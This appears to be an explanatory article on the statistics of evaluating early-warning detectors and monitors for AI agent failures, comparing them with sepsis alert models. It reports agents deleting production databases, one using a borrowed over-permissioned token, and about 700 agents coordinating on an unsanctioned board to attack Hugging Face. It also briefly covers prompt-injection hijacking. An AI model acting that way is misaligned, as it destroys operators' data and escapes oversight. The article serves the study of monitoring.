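# Statistical pitfalls in predicting rare AI agent failures from few labelled incidents

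## Agents, failures and early-warning detectors

An early-warning detector for AI agents is software that monitors an agent while it works and raises an alarm when a failure looks likely, so that a person or another program can step in before the damage occurs. Testing a detector means comparing its alarms with the failures that happened. This comparison is easy to get wrong when failures are few, clustered and mostly unlabelled, because a detector that is useless in practice can still score very well.

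An AI agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a company's database. At each step the model writes text and usually calls a tool, which returns a result that the model takes into account at the next step. One complete attempt at a task is a *run*, which many papers call a trajectory or a trace.

Because agents take actions, some of their mistakes are hard to undo. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted the production database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building, during a declared code freeze. In February 2026 an agent working on DataTalks.Club's infrastructure ran a teardown command using an outdated record of that infrastructure, and destroyed the production database along with its automatic snapshots. Two months later an agent at PocketOS hit a credential mismatch during a staging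 task, found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the volume that held both the database and its backups. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) describes all three cases; each time, the data was recovered from a layer that the agent could not reach. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* bases the need for live monitoring on an action's stakes, whether it can be reversed, and how much freedom the agent's design allows.

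### From prefix to alarm

A reader of the log might have found some of the steps before the PocketOS deletion odd: the mismatch, the unrelated file and the borrowed token. The part of a run that has happened so far is its *prefix*, and a detector that has to warn in time can use only that. After every step, the detector computes a risk score from the current prefix. It raises an *alarm* the first time the score crosses a *threshold* that the operator set beforehand. If the alarm had come when the agent opened the unrelated file, and the deletion had come four steps later, the *lead time* would have been four steps.

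A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but also more false ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) takes the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen small share of those runs would cross it.

A prediction also needs a *horizon*, which is how far ahead it applies. The same alarm can be right as a prediction that a run will fail but wrong as a prediction that it will fail within five steps, because the failure may come later. With a five-step horizon, a prefix is positive if the failure comes within the next five steps and negative otherwise.

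Failed runs may be too short for warnings many steps ahead. Dubey found that 61% of 771 failed runs from a public collection ended within three steps of the point where things went wrong, and only 53 had nine steps or more. In *When Evidence is Sparse*, Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three language models reread failed runs and rate how relevant each step was to the failure. On two agent benchmarks, the first highly rated step came, on average, 63% and 69% of the way through the run. Because these ratings were made in hindsight, they do not establish what a detector could have picked up earlier, but they suggest that much of the visible evidence comes late.

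### What detectors read, and where their labels come from

The most direct input to a detector is the text of the agent's steps. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to read each prefix of a run and answer "continue" or "alarm". If it answers "alarm", it also names the step and the agent at fault. Baidya and colleagues convert each step and its recent context into a list of 1,024 numbers, then use these to estimate the probability that the run will fail. They leave the decision to a learned rule called α-STOP, which has a single setting, α, that trades accuracy against speed. Dubey adds the model's uncertainty about its own words and a record of tool calls, errors and delays, and fits his detector only on successful runs. PrefixGuard, a related system, learns from the final outcomes of runs.

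In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) read the model's *activations*, the internal numbers from which it computes the next word. A simple linear formula (a *probe*) turns these into a risk score at each of the first six rounds, and the run stops as soon as one score is too high. In the first round, detectors that used only the agent's behaviour did barely better than chance, while the probes already did as well as the behavioural detectors did in any round. In the best case, early stopping cut the amount of generated text by 60% at a setting meant to let 90% of the would-be successes finish. A company that rents a model through an online interface usually cannot see its activations. Dubey designed his detector for that situation, though he concedes that activations beat outside signals. A developer monitoring its own models can combine both kinds of input. OpenAI's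 *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and then human responders.

Nearly all of these detectors learn from labelled runs, and all of them need labels for testing. The easiest label to obtain is the run's final outcome, such as whether the program passes its tests or the customer's problem is solved. Baidya et al. and Ruan et al. train on such outcomes, which give one label per run and do not show where a run went wrong.

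Zhang and colleagues used model judges to find the exact step that caused a failure. For a run that had failed on its own, they used five calls to a language model to propose a culprit and three more to check each proposal against four criteria. They kept the label only if at least two of the three checks found all four criteria satisfied. Model judges also make mistakes. When Dubey ran one on 161 labelled prompts, it caught 55% of the failures and flagged 5% of the healthy cases, whereas his earlier cost analysis had assumed 90% and 2%.

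Human review is slower and more expensive than automated review, so people usually review only some runs. Baidya and colleagues used human annotators to check their model ratings on 50 runs. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a model at OpenAI reviews the agents' sessions after they end and passes suspicious ones to people. Sessions the model doesn't flag get no human label from this process.

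### Common in benchmarks, rare in deployment

Agents often fail on benchmarks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) cites failure rates from 41% to 86.7% across seven agent frameworks. In the three large collections of runs that it analyses for agent behaviour, 83%, 52% and 58% of the runs fail. In Zhang and colleagues' collection, 1,114 of 2,272 runs (49%) fail.

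The share of failures is high mostly by design. A benchmark that every agent passes cannot rank agents, so benchmark makers choose tasks near the limit of what models can do. Researchers who study failure then raise the share further. Baidya and colleagues avoided the strongest models when they generated runs on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, because those models would have succeeded too often. With weaker models, 33% of the runs failed. Zhang and colleagues created at least 580 of the failures in their collection by planting errors in successful runs. Benchmarks also count any wrong answer as a failure, even if it would be harmless outside the test.

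Deployment reverses most of this. Operators tend to give agents work they can usually do, restrict their permissions, and fear a narrow class of failures, such as deleting a database or paying the wrong account. Tarre reported that OpenAI's monitor had produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in tens of millions of internal runs, and none at the highest severity. Many of those alerts came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. Even moderate alerts therefore came at most once per 10,000 runs, though this counts only what the monitor caught.

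Public records do not supply a better rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. An agent built on a generative model had acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those (24%) involved real harm. That percentage is a share of disclosed events, and nobody discloses the runs in which nothing happened. Kumar and colleagues rule out using the registry to estimate failure rates.

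Some kinds of failure can be rare even in the laboratory. Dubey planned to study agents that invent facts and set a minimum of ten cases. The 55 planned runs produced two. All 175 of his runs without planted errors produced nine, and he did not claim he could detect these failures.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a benchmark test covers 200 runs, of which 80 fail, and the detector's alarms fall like this:

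| | Run failed | Run succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| No alarm | 20 | 108 | 128 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

*Recall* is the share of failures for which the detector raised an alarm (60 of 80, or 75%). The *false-positive rate* is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm (12 of 120, or 10%). Each is calculated from a single column of the table. *Precision* is calculated from the top row and is the share of alarms that were followed by a real failure (60 of 72, or 83%). The *base rate* is the share of all runs that fail (80 of 200, or 40%). Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends directly on the base rate.

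All of these except the base rate change with the threshold. To summarize all thresholds in one number, researchers usually report the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the fraction of all pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here there are 80 × 120 = 9,600 pairs. If the only scores are "alarm" and "no alarm", the failed run scores higher in 60 × 108 = 6,480 pairs and ties in 2,880, so the AUROC is (6,480 + 1,440) / 9,600 = 0.825, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

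Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report that published detectors of agent failure often reach an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.94. AUROC is computed by comparing pairs of runs, one failed and one successful. In the collections they studied, more than 99.93% of these pairs compared runs of different tasks or different agents, so a high AUROC there may mean only that the detector recognises hard tasks. Suppose one agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a failure risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9, without reading any of the runs, has an AUROC of 0.90 across both tasks but only 0.50 within either one.

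The *AUPRC* is the area under the curve of precision against recall. As the threshold falls, recall rises and precision usually drops. When every run sets off an alarm, recall is 100% and precision equals the base rate. A detector that raises alarms at random has about that precision at every threshold, so its AUPRC is about 0.40 in this example and would be about 0.01 if one run in a hundred failed. Its AUROC would be about 0.5 in both cases.

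Each of these figures comes from a limited number of runs, and another 200 runs would give somewhat different figures. A *confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the whole test many times and computed a 95% interval each time, at least about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The standard careful choice for a simple share such as recall is the *exact binomial interval*, also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. It gives the range of true rates that could reasonably have produced the observed count. With 60 alarms for 80 failures, the interval runs from 64% to 84%. The lower end is the true recall at which 60 or more alarms would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the true recall at which 60 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. "Exact" means that the calculation uses binomial probabilities instead of the bell-curve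 approximation, which is unreliable for small counts. The method assumes that the cases are independent and share the same underlying rate.

Ruan and colleagues use a one-sided version to guarantee that their detector rarely stops a run that would have succeeded. They call the share of successful runs that it doesn't stop "recall", which is one minus the false-positive rate in the terms above. In the best case, the detector stops none of the *n* successful runs in a test. If the true recall is *p*, this happens with probability *p*ⁿ, and setting that equal to 5% gives a lower bound on recall of 0.05^(1/*n*). With 114 successful runs, the bound is 97.4%. Guaranteeing 98% recall takes at least 149 successful runs, and 99% takes at least 299, however good the detector is.

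### An invented fleet

Companies seldom publish enough data about real deployments for anyone to check the arithmetic, so this example is invented. Over 100 days, a company's agents complete 50,000 runs of 40 steps each, which gives 2,000,000 prefixes. Twenty runs fail, in 12 *incidents*. An incident is one or more failures with a common cause, such as an expired password that makes several agents fail on the same morning. The detector has a five-step horizon, so each failed run contributes five positive prefixes, for a total of 100.

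| | In the fleet | Flagged by the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Positive prefixes | 100 | 80 |
| Failed runs | 20 | 16 |
| Incidents | 12 | 10 |
| Successful runs | 49,980 | 1% (about 500) |

### Three older fields

Seismologists, lenders and hospitals have worked with similar data for decades. Seismologists compare earthquake alarms with a catalogue in which large earthquakes are few and aftershocks follow one another closely. Lenders estimate which borrowers will default, but defaults cluster in recessions, and lenders never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Hospitals repeatedly compute a risk score from a patient's pulse, breathing and blood pressure to catch deterioration before a cardiac arrest, but a nurse who responds to an alarm may prevent the arrest that would have confirmed the alarm was correct.

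In each case someone scores a record that keeps growing, the events are rare and often related, and some of what happened is never observed. Agents are easier to study in one respect, because an operator can restart the same task from the same point and see how often it fails, which is impossible with a geological fault, a borrower or a patient.

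## What counts as one failure and one alarm

The detector in the invented fleet flagged 80 of 100 positive prefixes, 16 of 20 failed runs and 10 of 12 incidents, so its recall is 80% by prefix, 80% by run and 83% by incident. These figures are close only because of how the failures are spread across incidents in this example. Suppose instead that one expired password had caused nine of the 20 failures and that the other eleven each had a separate cause. A detector that caught all nine password failures and seven of the others would have a recall of 80% by run (16 of 20) but 67% by incident (8 of 12). A detector that caught five of the password failures and all eleven others would also have a recall of 80% by run, but 100% by incident (12 of 12).

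The false-positive rate depends even more on the unit. About 500 successful runs, or 1%, set off an alarm. If the score stayed above the threshold for four steps in each of those runs, the detector falsely flagged 2,000 of 1,999,900 negative prefixes, or 0.1%, which is a tenth of the rate per run. Longer runs widen the gap. A detector with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps, would raise a false alarm in 4% of successful 40-step runs and 33% of successful 400-step runs.

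Counting prefixes helps an operator judge, in the middle of a run, whether a high score means a failure is close. Counting runs shows how many failing runs get at least one warning and how many good runs get a false alarm. To learn how many separate problems the detector would have caught, the operator has to count incidents.

### One sepsis model, two scores

Hospital data show how far the answers can diverge. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model version 2, part of the records software in hundreds of American hospitals, gives each patient a new risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 31,951 stays at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston. Sepsis developed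 in 1,049 stays (3.3%). Staff did not see the scores during the test, so no alert could change a patient's treatment.

The AUROC was 0.86 when each stay counted once and 0.62 when each prediction for the same patients counted separately. At an alert threshold of 25, the same change lowered precision from 14.5% to 4%, or from about 6 false alerts per true alert to about 24.

Counting each stay once requires choosing a single score to represent it. Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Suppose a patient develops sepsis at hour 60, and their score crossed the threshold at hours 10 and 30. Staff would have experienced both alerts as false, but the calculation excludes them because they fall outside the eight-hour window. Nobody could have identified that window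 at the time, because it depends on when sepsis began.

The two groups also get different numbers of chances to produce a high score. Suppose the model produced four random scores an hour. A patient with sepsis and a full eight-hour window would get 32. The median stay without sepsis lasted 4.7 hours, which allows about 19. The highest of the 51 scores would belong to the patient with sepsis with probability 32/51, so the model would have an AUROC of 0.63 against stays of that length. But a quarter of the stays without sepsis lasted more than 30.4 hours, and the AUROC against a 30.4-hour stay would be 0.21. Real scores change slowly, which weakens both effects, and many patients developed sepsis too early to have a full eight-hour window. The unequal windows can therefore raise or lower the AUROC, depending on how long patients stay. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this kind of scoring inflates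 the AUROC overall.

For the count by prediction, they took each patient's highest score of the past two hours, every hour from two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis began within the next eight hours. This produced a separate AUROC for each hour since admission, and 0.62 is their average, weighted by the number of observations. This comparison is fairer because every score is judged over the same eight-hour window, but it is also harder because patients are compared only with others who have been in hospital equally long. Both differences contribute to the drop from 0.86 to 0.62, and the study does not separate their effects.

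### Four other hospital systems

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the same product on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems and found a much smaller drop. Their figures below use a four-hour prediction horizon and, at each site, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, counted by visit.

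| Hospital system | AUROC by stay or visit | AUROC by prediction | Precision by stay or visit | Precision by prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts (8-hour horizon) | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 4% |
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.75 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.86 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.86 | 20% | 2% |

All four systems had tuned the model to their own past patients, while Tufts used the general version, but this difference is probably not the whole explanation. The general version scored 0.86 by stay, in the middle of the tuned versions' range, so tuning would have to help individual predictions far more than whole stays to explain everything.

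The method of calculation is a more plausible explanation. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients within each hour since admission. Wong and colleagues give one AUROC per site and horizon, which appears to pool predictions from all hours. Pooling means that one patient's score from the third hour is ranked against other patients' scores from the ninth day. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours, and 13.6% of predictions in the first two hours reached the alert threshold, compared with 1.7–2.9% later. A model can therefore get a good pooled AUROC partly by giving high scores to new arrivals. Similarly, agent detectors can score well partly by recognising hard tasks.

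Two further differences may have improved the four systems' results. Staff there saw the alerts, which may have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that form part of the definition of sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they found no change in how often sepsis was recorded. They also excluded patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood-count result, because the model is unreliable for them. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Finding out which difference matters most would require doing both calculations on one hospital's data.

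Precision by prediction was between 2% and 4% everywhere, so the precision columns show no such contrast. It fell by a larger factor in the four systems than at Tufts. Staff in the four systems still received false alerts despite the high AUROC by prediction.

### When the whole stay is the right unit

Some decisions are made once per patient, such as whether to put a patient on a sepsis watchlist. Wong and colleagues suggest using the model for this, and it then makes little difference whether sepsis begins in three hours or thirty. When they extended the horizon to the rest of the stay, precision by prediction rose to 13–26%, although the AUROC fell to 0.72–0.83. Staff would have to check 24 to 69 alerts to find one true case at a four-hour horizon, but only 4 to 8 over the whole stay.

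Counting predictions also gives long stays more weight. At Michigan, a quarter of patients had 19 predictions or fewer and another quarter had at least 299, so one patient can count sixteen times as much as another. The result depends on the horizon too, because an alert nine hours before onset counts as wrong if the horizon is eight hours. Tuttle and colleagues concede that these choices make their figure harder to interpret and that neither unit is right for every purpose.

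They accept that the usual method's recall and false-positive rate are each meaningful alone, but object to combining them because the two come from windows of different lengths. A researcher could avoid this problem and still use the stay as the unit by comparing each sepsis patient with patients who had stayed at least as long without sepsis, over the same hours.

An AI agent's run can also be stopped only once. The probes that Ruan and colleagues built end a run at the first alarm, so the run is the natural unit for them. The probes read only the first six rounds, so a long run gets no more chances of an alarm than a short one. A detector that watches runs of any length gives longer runs more chances. If failing runs tend to be longer, even random scores will peak higher in them, and the detector will seem to predict the failures.

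### Good ranking without early warnings

Agent benchmarks show a similar split. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that converts each step of a run into fixed fields, such as the tool, its result and its status. In the version described here, a small recurrent network then updates the risk score after every step. A prefix, meaning the run up to a given step, is labelled positive if the run fails and at most three steps remain. A failed run therefore has up to four positive prefixes, including the complete run, when it is too late to prevent the failure.

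On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the detector's AUPRC was 0.900, where guessing would give 0.363. The researchers then chose a threshold as an operator might, allowing alarms in at most 10% of the successful runs in a calibration set. With that threshold the detector raised an alarm in 28.7% of the failed WebArena runs. In only 0.7% of them did the alarm come before the final four prefixes. The other benchmarks, which cover customer-service dialogue (τ²-Bench), coding and command-line work, had a lower AUPRC but far more useful alarms:

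| Benchmark | AUPRC for guessing | AUPRC of the detector | Failed runs with any alarm | Failed runs with an alarm before the final four prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.363 | 0.900 | 28.7% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.089 | 0.696 | 97.9% | 19.2% |
| SkillsBench | 0.092 | 0.533 | 95.4% | 3.9% |
| TerminalBench | 0.070 | 0.557 | 96.5% | 17.8% |

Much of this is explained by the make-up of the WebArena data, in which only 7.9% of runs succeed. The test set holds 493 runs with 4,548 prefixes, of which about 2,900 are negative. If its runs succeed at the same rate, about 39 of them are successes, and at average length they supply about 360 of the negative prefixes. The other seven-eighths of the negatives come from the earlier parts of runs that went on to fail. The AUPRC therefore mostly measures whether the detector can tell the end of a failing run from its beginning. An operator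 needs the detector to tell failing runs from successful ones, but that ability accounts for little of the score. An alarm five steps before a failure also counts as false, even though it is a useful warning.

Huang and colleagues also worked out how high the AUPRC can go when some failures have left no trace yet. Call the share of positive prefixes that contain visible evidence π, and the share of all prefixes that are positive *r*. The remaining positives look exactly like negatives. The best possible detector ranks every visible positive first, so its precision stays at 100% until recall reaches π. After that it can only guess, and precision slides down to *r* as recall approaches 100%. The area under that curve is the ceiling:

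π + *r*(1 − π)² / (1 − π*r*) + [*r*π(1 − π)(1 − *r*) / (1 − π*r*)²] × ln(1/(π*r*))

If half of the positive prefixes contain evidence, the ceiling on AUPRC is 0.76 at WebArena's base rate of 36.3% and 0.58 at TerminalBench's 7.0%. In the invented fleet, where one prefix in 20,000 is positive, it would be 0.50. So a difference in AUPRC between two benchmarks may reflect only how common positive prefixes are.

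The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate what share of positive prefixes must contain visible evidence for a detector to reach a given score. A score of 0.900 on WebArena requires at least 78%, and 0.557 on TerminalBench requires at least 48%. Huang and colleagues treat these as minimum requirements and do not claim to have measured the true shares. The high WebArena figure is compatible with the lack of early alarms there, because it covers only the final four prefixes of each failed run, and a detector can find plenty of evidence in those prefixes and none before them. Huang and colleagues explain on their project page that many WebArena failures become distinguishable only late.

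Whether an alarm in the final steps is too late depends on how long the response takes. Software that automatically blocks a database deletion may need only one step's notice, while a person who has to read the log first needs more. On SkillsBench, the detector caught 95.4% of failures but only 3.9% of them early, which would be adequate for automatic blocking but not for human review.

### How early is early

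In two county emergency departments in Houston, the first version of Epic's sepsis model gave staff a median lead time of 0 minutes. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied 145,885 visits, 5,433 of which involved sepsis. The model raised an alert in 2,253 of those sepsis visits, and in half of these the alert came after sepsis had begun.

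If an alert at any time during the visit counts, recall is 41.5%. If sepsis has to begin within six hours of the alert, the study reports a recall of 14.7%. That figure is too high because the calculation treats 1,703 patients with sepsis, whose alerts came at the wrong time, as patients without sepsis. Their alerts correctly count as false positives, but the patients are left out of the cases to be caught. This leaves 3,730 cases, made up of 550 with timely alerts and 3,180 without an alert. With all 5,433 cases included, timely recall is 10%.

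Lead time also depends on whether it is measured from when the score crosses the threshold or from when someone sees the alert. In Houston, an alert appeared only once the score had crossed the threshold and someone had opened the patient's chart. If the score crossed at noon and nobody opened the chart until two o'clock, staff had two hours less warning than the model's log would indicate. A detector for agents has the same gap if it writes its alarms to a dashboard that people check twice a day.

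The choice of end point for lead time can matter more. Wong and colleagues measured lead time up to when patients met the formal criteria for sepsis, and again up to the first sign that staff already suspected it, such as an order for antibiotics. In Oregon, the median was 10.3 hours with the first end point and 3.4 hours with the second. For an agent that deletes a database, lead time could end at the deletion or at an earlier step, when a person watching would have intervened anyway.

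Very long lead times are also suspect. In a quarter of the sepsis cases the model caught in Oregon, the first alert came more than 81 hours before onset. Counting by visit scores each of these alerts as correct, but some may have reflected the patient's general frailty, and others may have been false alarms in patients who happened to develop sepsis later.

Average lead time also depends on how a study treats failures that had no alarm. Both sepsis studies of version 2 give lead times only for the cases the model caught. At Tufts, these were 62% of cases, with a median lead time of two hours. Huang and colleagues average over all failed runs and enter zero for the missed ones. On WebArena, this gives an average lead of 2.6% of the run. Dividing by the 28.7% of failures that had an alarm gives about 9% for those runs, which is less than one step at the average length of 8.6 steps. On TerminalBench,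 the same calculation gives 22%, or about eight steps out of 37. Either convention is defensible, but studies that report lead time only for caught failures should also report recall, because a detector that catches only the slowest and most obvious failures can have an excellent median lead time.

### Repeated alarms and muting

A score that stays high for an hour can produce dozens of alarms about one problem. In *Early Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2020) faced this issue when predicting dangerous drops in blood pressure for 1,072 intensive-care patients from readings taken every minute. Their *event recall* is the share of events with at least one timely alarm, so further alarms about the same event do not raise it.

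They treat false alarms in the same way. Each one stays active for 60 minutes, and any others in that period count as repeats. The false alarms left after removing repeats are *discounted false positives*, so six false alarms in two bursts count as two. They define *reduced precision* as the number of events caught, divided by that number plus the discounted false positives.

Suppose a detector catches three events, raising ten alarms for each, and also produces those six false alarms. Ordinary precision is 30 of 36, or 83%, because it counts each caught event ten times. Reduced precision counts each event once and merges the six false alarms into two, which gives 3 of 5, or 60%. Merging only the false alarms would give 30 of 32, or 94%, so the true alarms have to be merged too.

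Even after merging, Cerqueira and colleagues' own hospital detector caught 83% of the episodes with a reduced precision of 9%, or about ten bursts of false alarms for every episode caught. The 60-minute period is also a choice. A detector that alarms falsely without a break for five hours has five discounted false positives, and so does one that alarms falsely for a single minute in each of those hours. The counts are equal even though a nurse might silence the first detector with one action and would be interrupted five times by the second.

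Unlike discounting, which changes only how alerts are scored, muting changes which alerts people see. Many hospitals suppress further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour mute, the AUROC by prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suggest that patients who later develop sepsis often set off false alerts early, which then suppress the alerts that would have come closer to onset. Wong and colleagues also simulated an eight-hour mute, which cut the number of alerts substantially but left precision low.

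The same problem can easily arise with agents. Suppose a detector has a five-step horizon and mutes itself for five steps after each alarm. It raises an alarm at step 20, and the run fails at step 26. The failure is one step beyond the horizon, so the alarm counts as false. The detector is muted from step 21 to step 25, so the failure also counts as missed. The detector is scored as having one false alarm and zero recall, although the operator had six steps' notice. Evaluators have to decide whether to treat a muted alarm as unnecessary, because the first was enough, or as a lost warning, because someone had already dismissed the first.

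### Where one incident ends

When a failure persists, one event can be counted as many successful predictions. Suppose a disease outbreak lasts ten days. A rule that predicts "same as yesterday" gets nine of those days right but misses the first, the only one that mattered. Similarly, if an agent repeats the same error for thirty steps, a detector can miss the first step and still get credit for the other twenty-nine.

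*Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series* (Dimitrovski, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2026) defines a new mildew event as the first positive day after a minimum number of clear days, so positive days close together count as one event. The models predicted whether a new event would begin within the next three to seven days. The test year contained only eight events, and the best models caught seven. Changing the required gap changed both the number of events and the conclusions about the models. The labels came from records of fungicide treatment, so what counted as an event depended partly on the grower's decisions.

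Grouping failures by the time between them is convenient because a program can do it. Grouping them by shared cause is better, since two agents can fail in the same minute for unrelated reasons, and one expired password can cause failures a week apart. But finding the cause takes investigation, and investigators can disagree about which failures it explains. The grouping rule therefore has to be written down before anyone sees which failures the detector caught. Otherwise a developer can inflate the detection rate by splitting incidents the detector caught and merging those it missed.

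### Seven hundred agents, one attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The attack counts as about 700 failed runs if each agent's work is one run, but as one incident if failures with a shared cause are counted together.

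Suppose a test set contains this attack and ten unrelated failures of one run each. A detector that flags all 700 attackers but misses the ten unrelated failures has a recall of 99% by run (700 of 710) and 9% by incident (1 of 11). A detector that flags one attacker and all ten unrelated failures has a recall of 1.5% by run (11 of 710) and 100% by incident. The second detector is better if one alarm leads the operator to the message board and lets them stop every attacker. If someone has to find and stop each agent separately, the second detector leaves the other 699 attackers running.

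The case also shows a weakness in counting by incident. A detector that flags 1% of runs at random would flag about seven of the 700 attackers. It would have a 99.9% chance of flagging at least one and getting credit for catching the attack, but only a 1% chance of catching a failure that involved a single run. Large incidents need a stricter rule than "at least one alarm". A test could require the share of the incident's runs that are flagged to be well above the detector's normal false-positive rate, or require an alarm before the first harmful action.

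Agents that used the board without joining the attack are hard to label. If all 700 attackers were among the 1,200 agents on the board, about 500 agents used it without attacking. Counted by run, a detector that flagged everyone on the board would have a precision of 58%, with about 500 false alarms. An operator would be unlikely to call those alarms false, since each one pointed to the place where agents were communicating against the rules. Counted by incident, they are repeats of a correct alarm.

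The right count for planning a response is 700, the number of agents someone had to stop. But the count is much closer to one when judging how well the detector would do on the next attack, because the agents were in contact and the seven-hundredth to join adds little to what the first few showed. A second attack, by agents that had never shared a message board with these, would be better evidence about the detector than the other 699 runs.

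## Base rates and the precision of alarms

Counted by run, the detector in the invented fleet catches 16 of 20 failures and raises an alarm in only 1% of successful runs. Because there are 49,980 successful runs, that 1% produces about 500 false alarms. An operator who opens one of the roughly 516 alarms therefore has about a 3% chance of finding a real failure.

The same calculation works for any detector. If *b* is the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false-positive rate, then

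precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

*bR* is the share of all runs that fail and set off an alarm, and (1 − *b*)*F* is the share that succeed but also set one off. In the fleet, *b* is 0.04%, so the alarm's precision is 0.00032 / (0.00032 + 0.009996), or 3.1%.

The ratio of true to false alarms equals the ratio of failures to successes multiplied by *R*/*F*. The fleet has one failure for every 2,499 successes, and *R*/*F* is 80, so there are about 31 false alarms for each true one. An alarm is strong evidence because it raises the odds of failure eightyfold, but those odds start so low that most alarms are still false.

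Better recall would hardly help. A detector that caught all 20 failures at the same false-positive rate would have a precision of 3.8% (20 of 520). For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.032%, or one false alarm in about 3,100 successful runs. The table gives the precision of a detector with 80% recall:

| Base rate | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 0.1% |
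|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 64% | 90% | 99% |
| 2% | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 44% |
| 0.04% (the fleet) | 0.6% | 3.1% | 24% |

In the 200-run benchmark test, where the base rate was 40%, the detector had 75% recall, a 10% false-positive rate and 83% precision. In the fleet, it would raise 15 true alarms and about 5,000 false ones, for a precision of 0.3%.

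A detector with low precision can still be useful. The fleet's 516 alarms come to about five a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, the operator spends 86 hours over the 100 days, or 5.4 hours for each failure caught. That is a reasonable amount of time to catch a deleted production database but excessive for a badly formatted report.

### A small error at every step

The fleet's 1% is a false-positive rate per run. If the detector instead had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, it would flag 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or 3.9%, of successful 40-step runs, producing about 1,960 false alarms. With the same 16 true alarms, precision would drop to 0.8%. To keep the rate per run at 1%, the detector would need a false-positive rate per step of 0.025% for 40-step runs and 0.0025% for 400-step runs.

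Real scores are not independent. A strange file that raised the score at step 12 is still in the prefix at step 13, so false alarms come in bursts, and a burst spoils one run where scattered alarms would have spoiled several. The exact relation is

share of successful runs flagged = (steps per run × false-positive rate per step) / (average number of flagged steps in a flagged run)

With 40 steps and a rate of 0.1%, the numerator is 4%. If flagged steps nearly always occur alone, close to 4% of successful runs get a false alarm. If they come in bursts of four, as in the fleet, the share is 1%. If the score stays high throughout every flagged run, the share falls to 0.1%, or 50 runs, and precision rises to 24%. The same per-step error rate can therefore give a precision anywhere from 0.8% to 24%. If a developer publishes only the per-step rate, the operator can't work out how many people it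 needs.

### Hijacked agents and balanced tests

An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, email or file that the agent reads. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of methods for detecting hijacked or otherwise abnormal runs. In the test sets that contained both normal and abnormal runs, 16% to 86% were attacks or anomalies, and none of the evaluations varied that share. Eight reported an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which changes with the base rate because precision does.

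A balanced test set does not distort recall or the false-positive rate. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) paired 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with 1,505 benign responses to the same requests, and measured how much misbehaviour 22 language models missed and how often they flagged a benign response. Both rates would be valid at any base rate, provided the cases were typical. For most of the models, fewer misses came with more false alarms. But precision and F1 depend on the base rate, so scores from a balanced test cannot be expected to hold where failures are rare.

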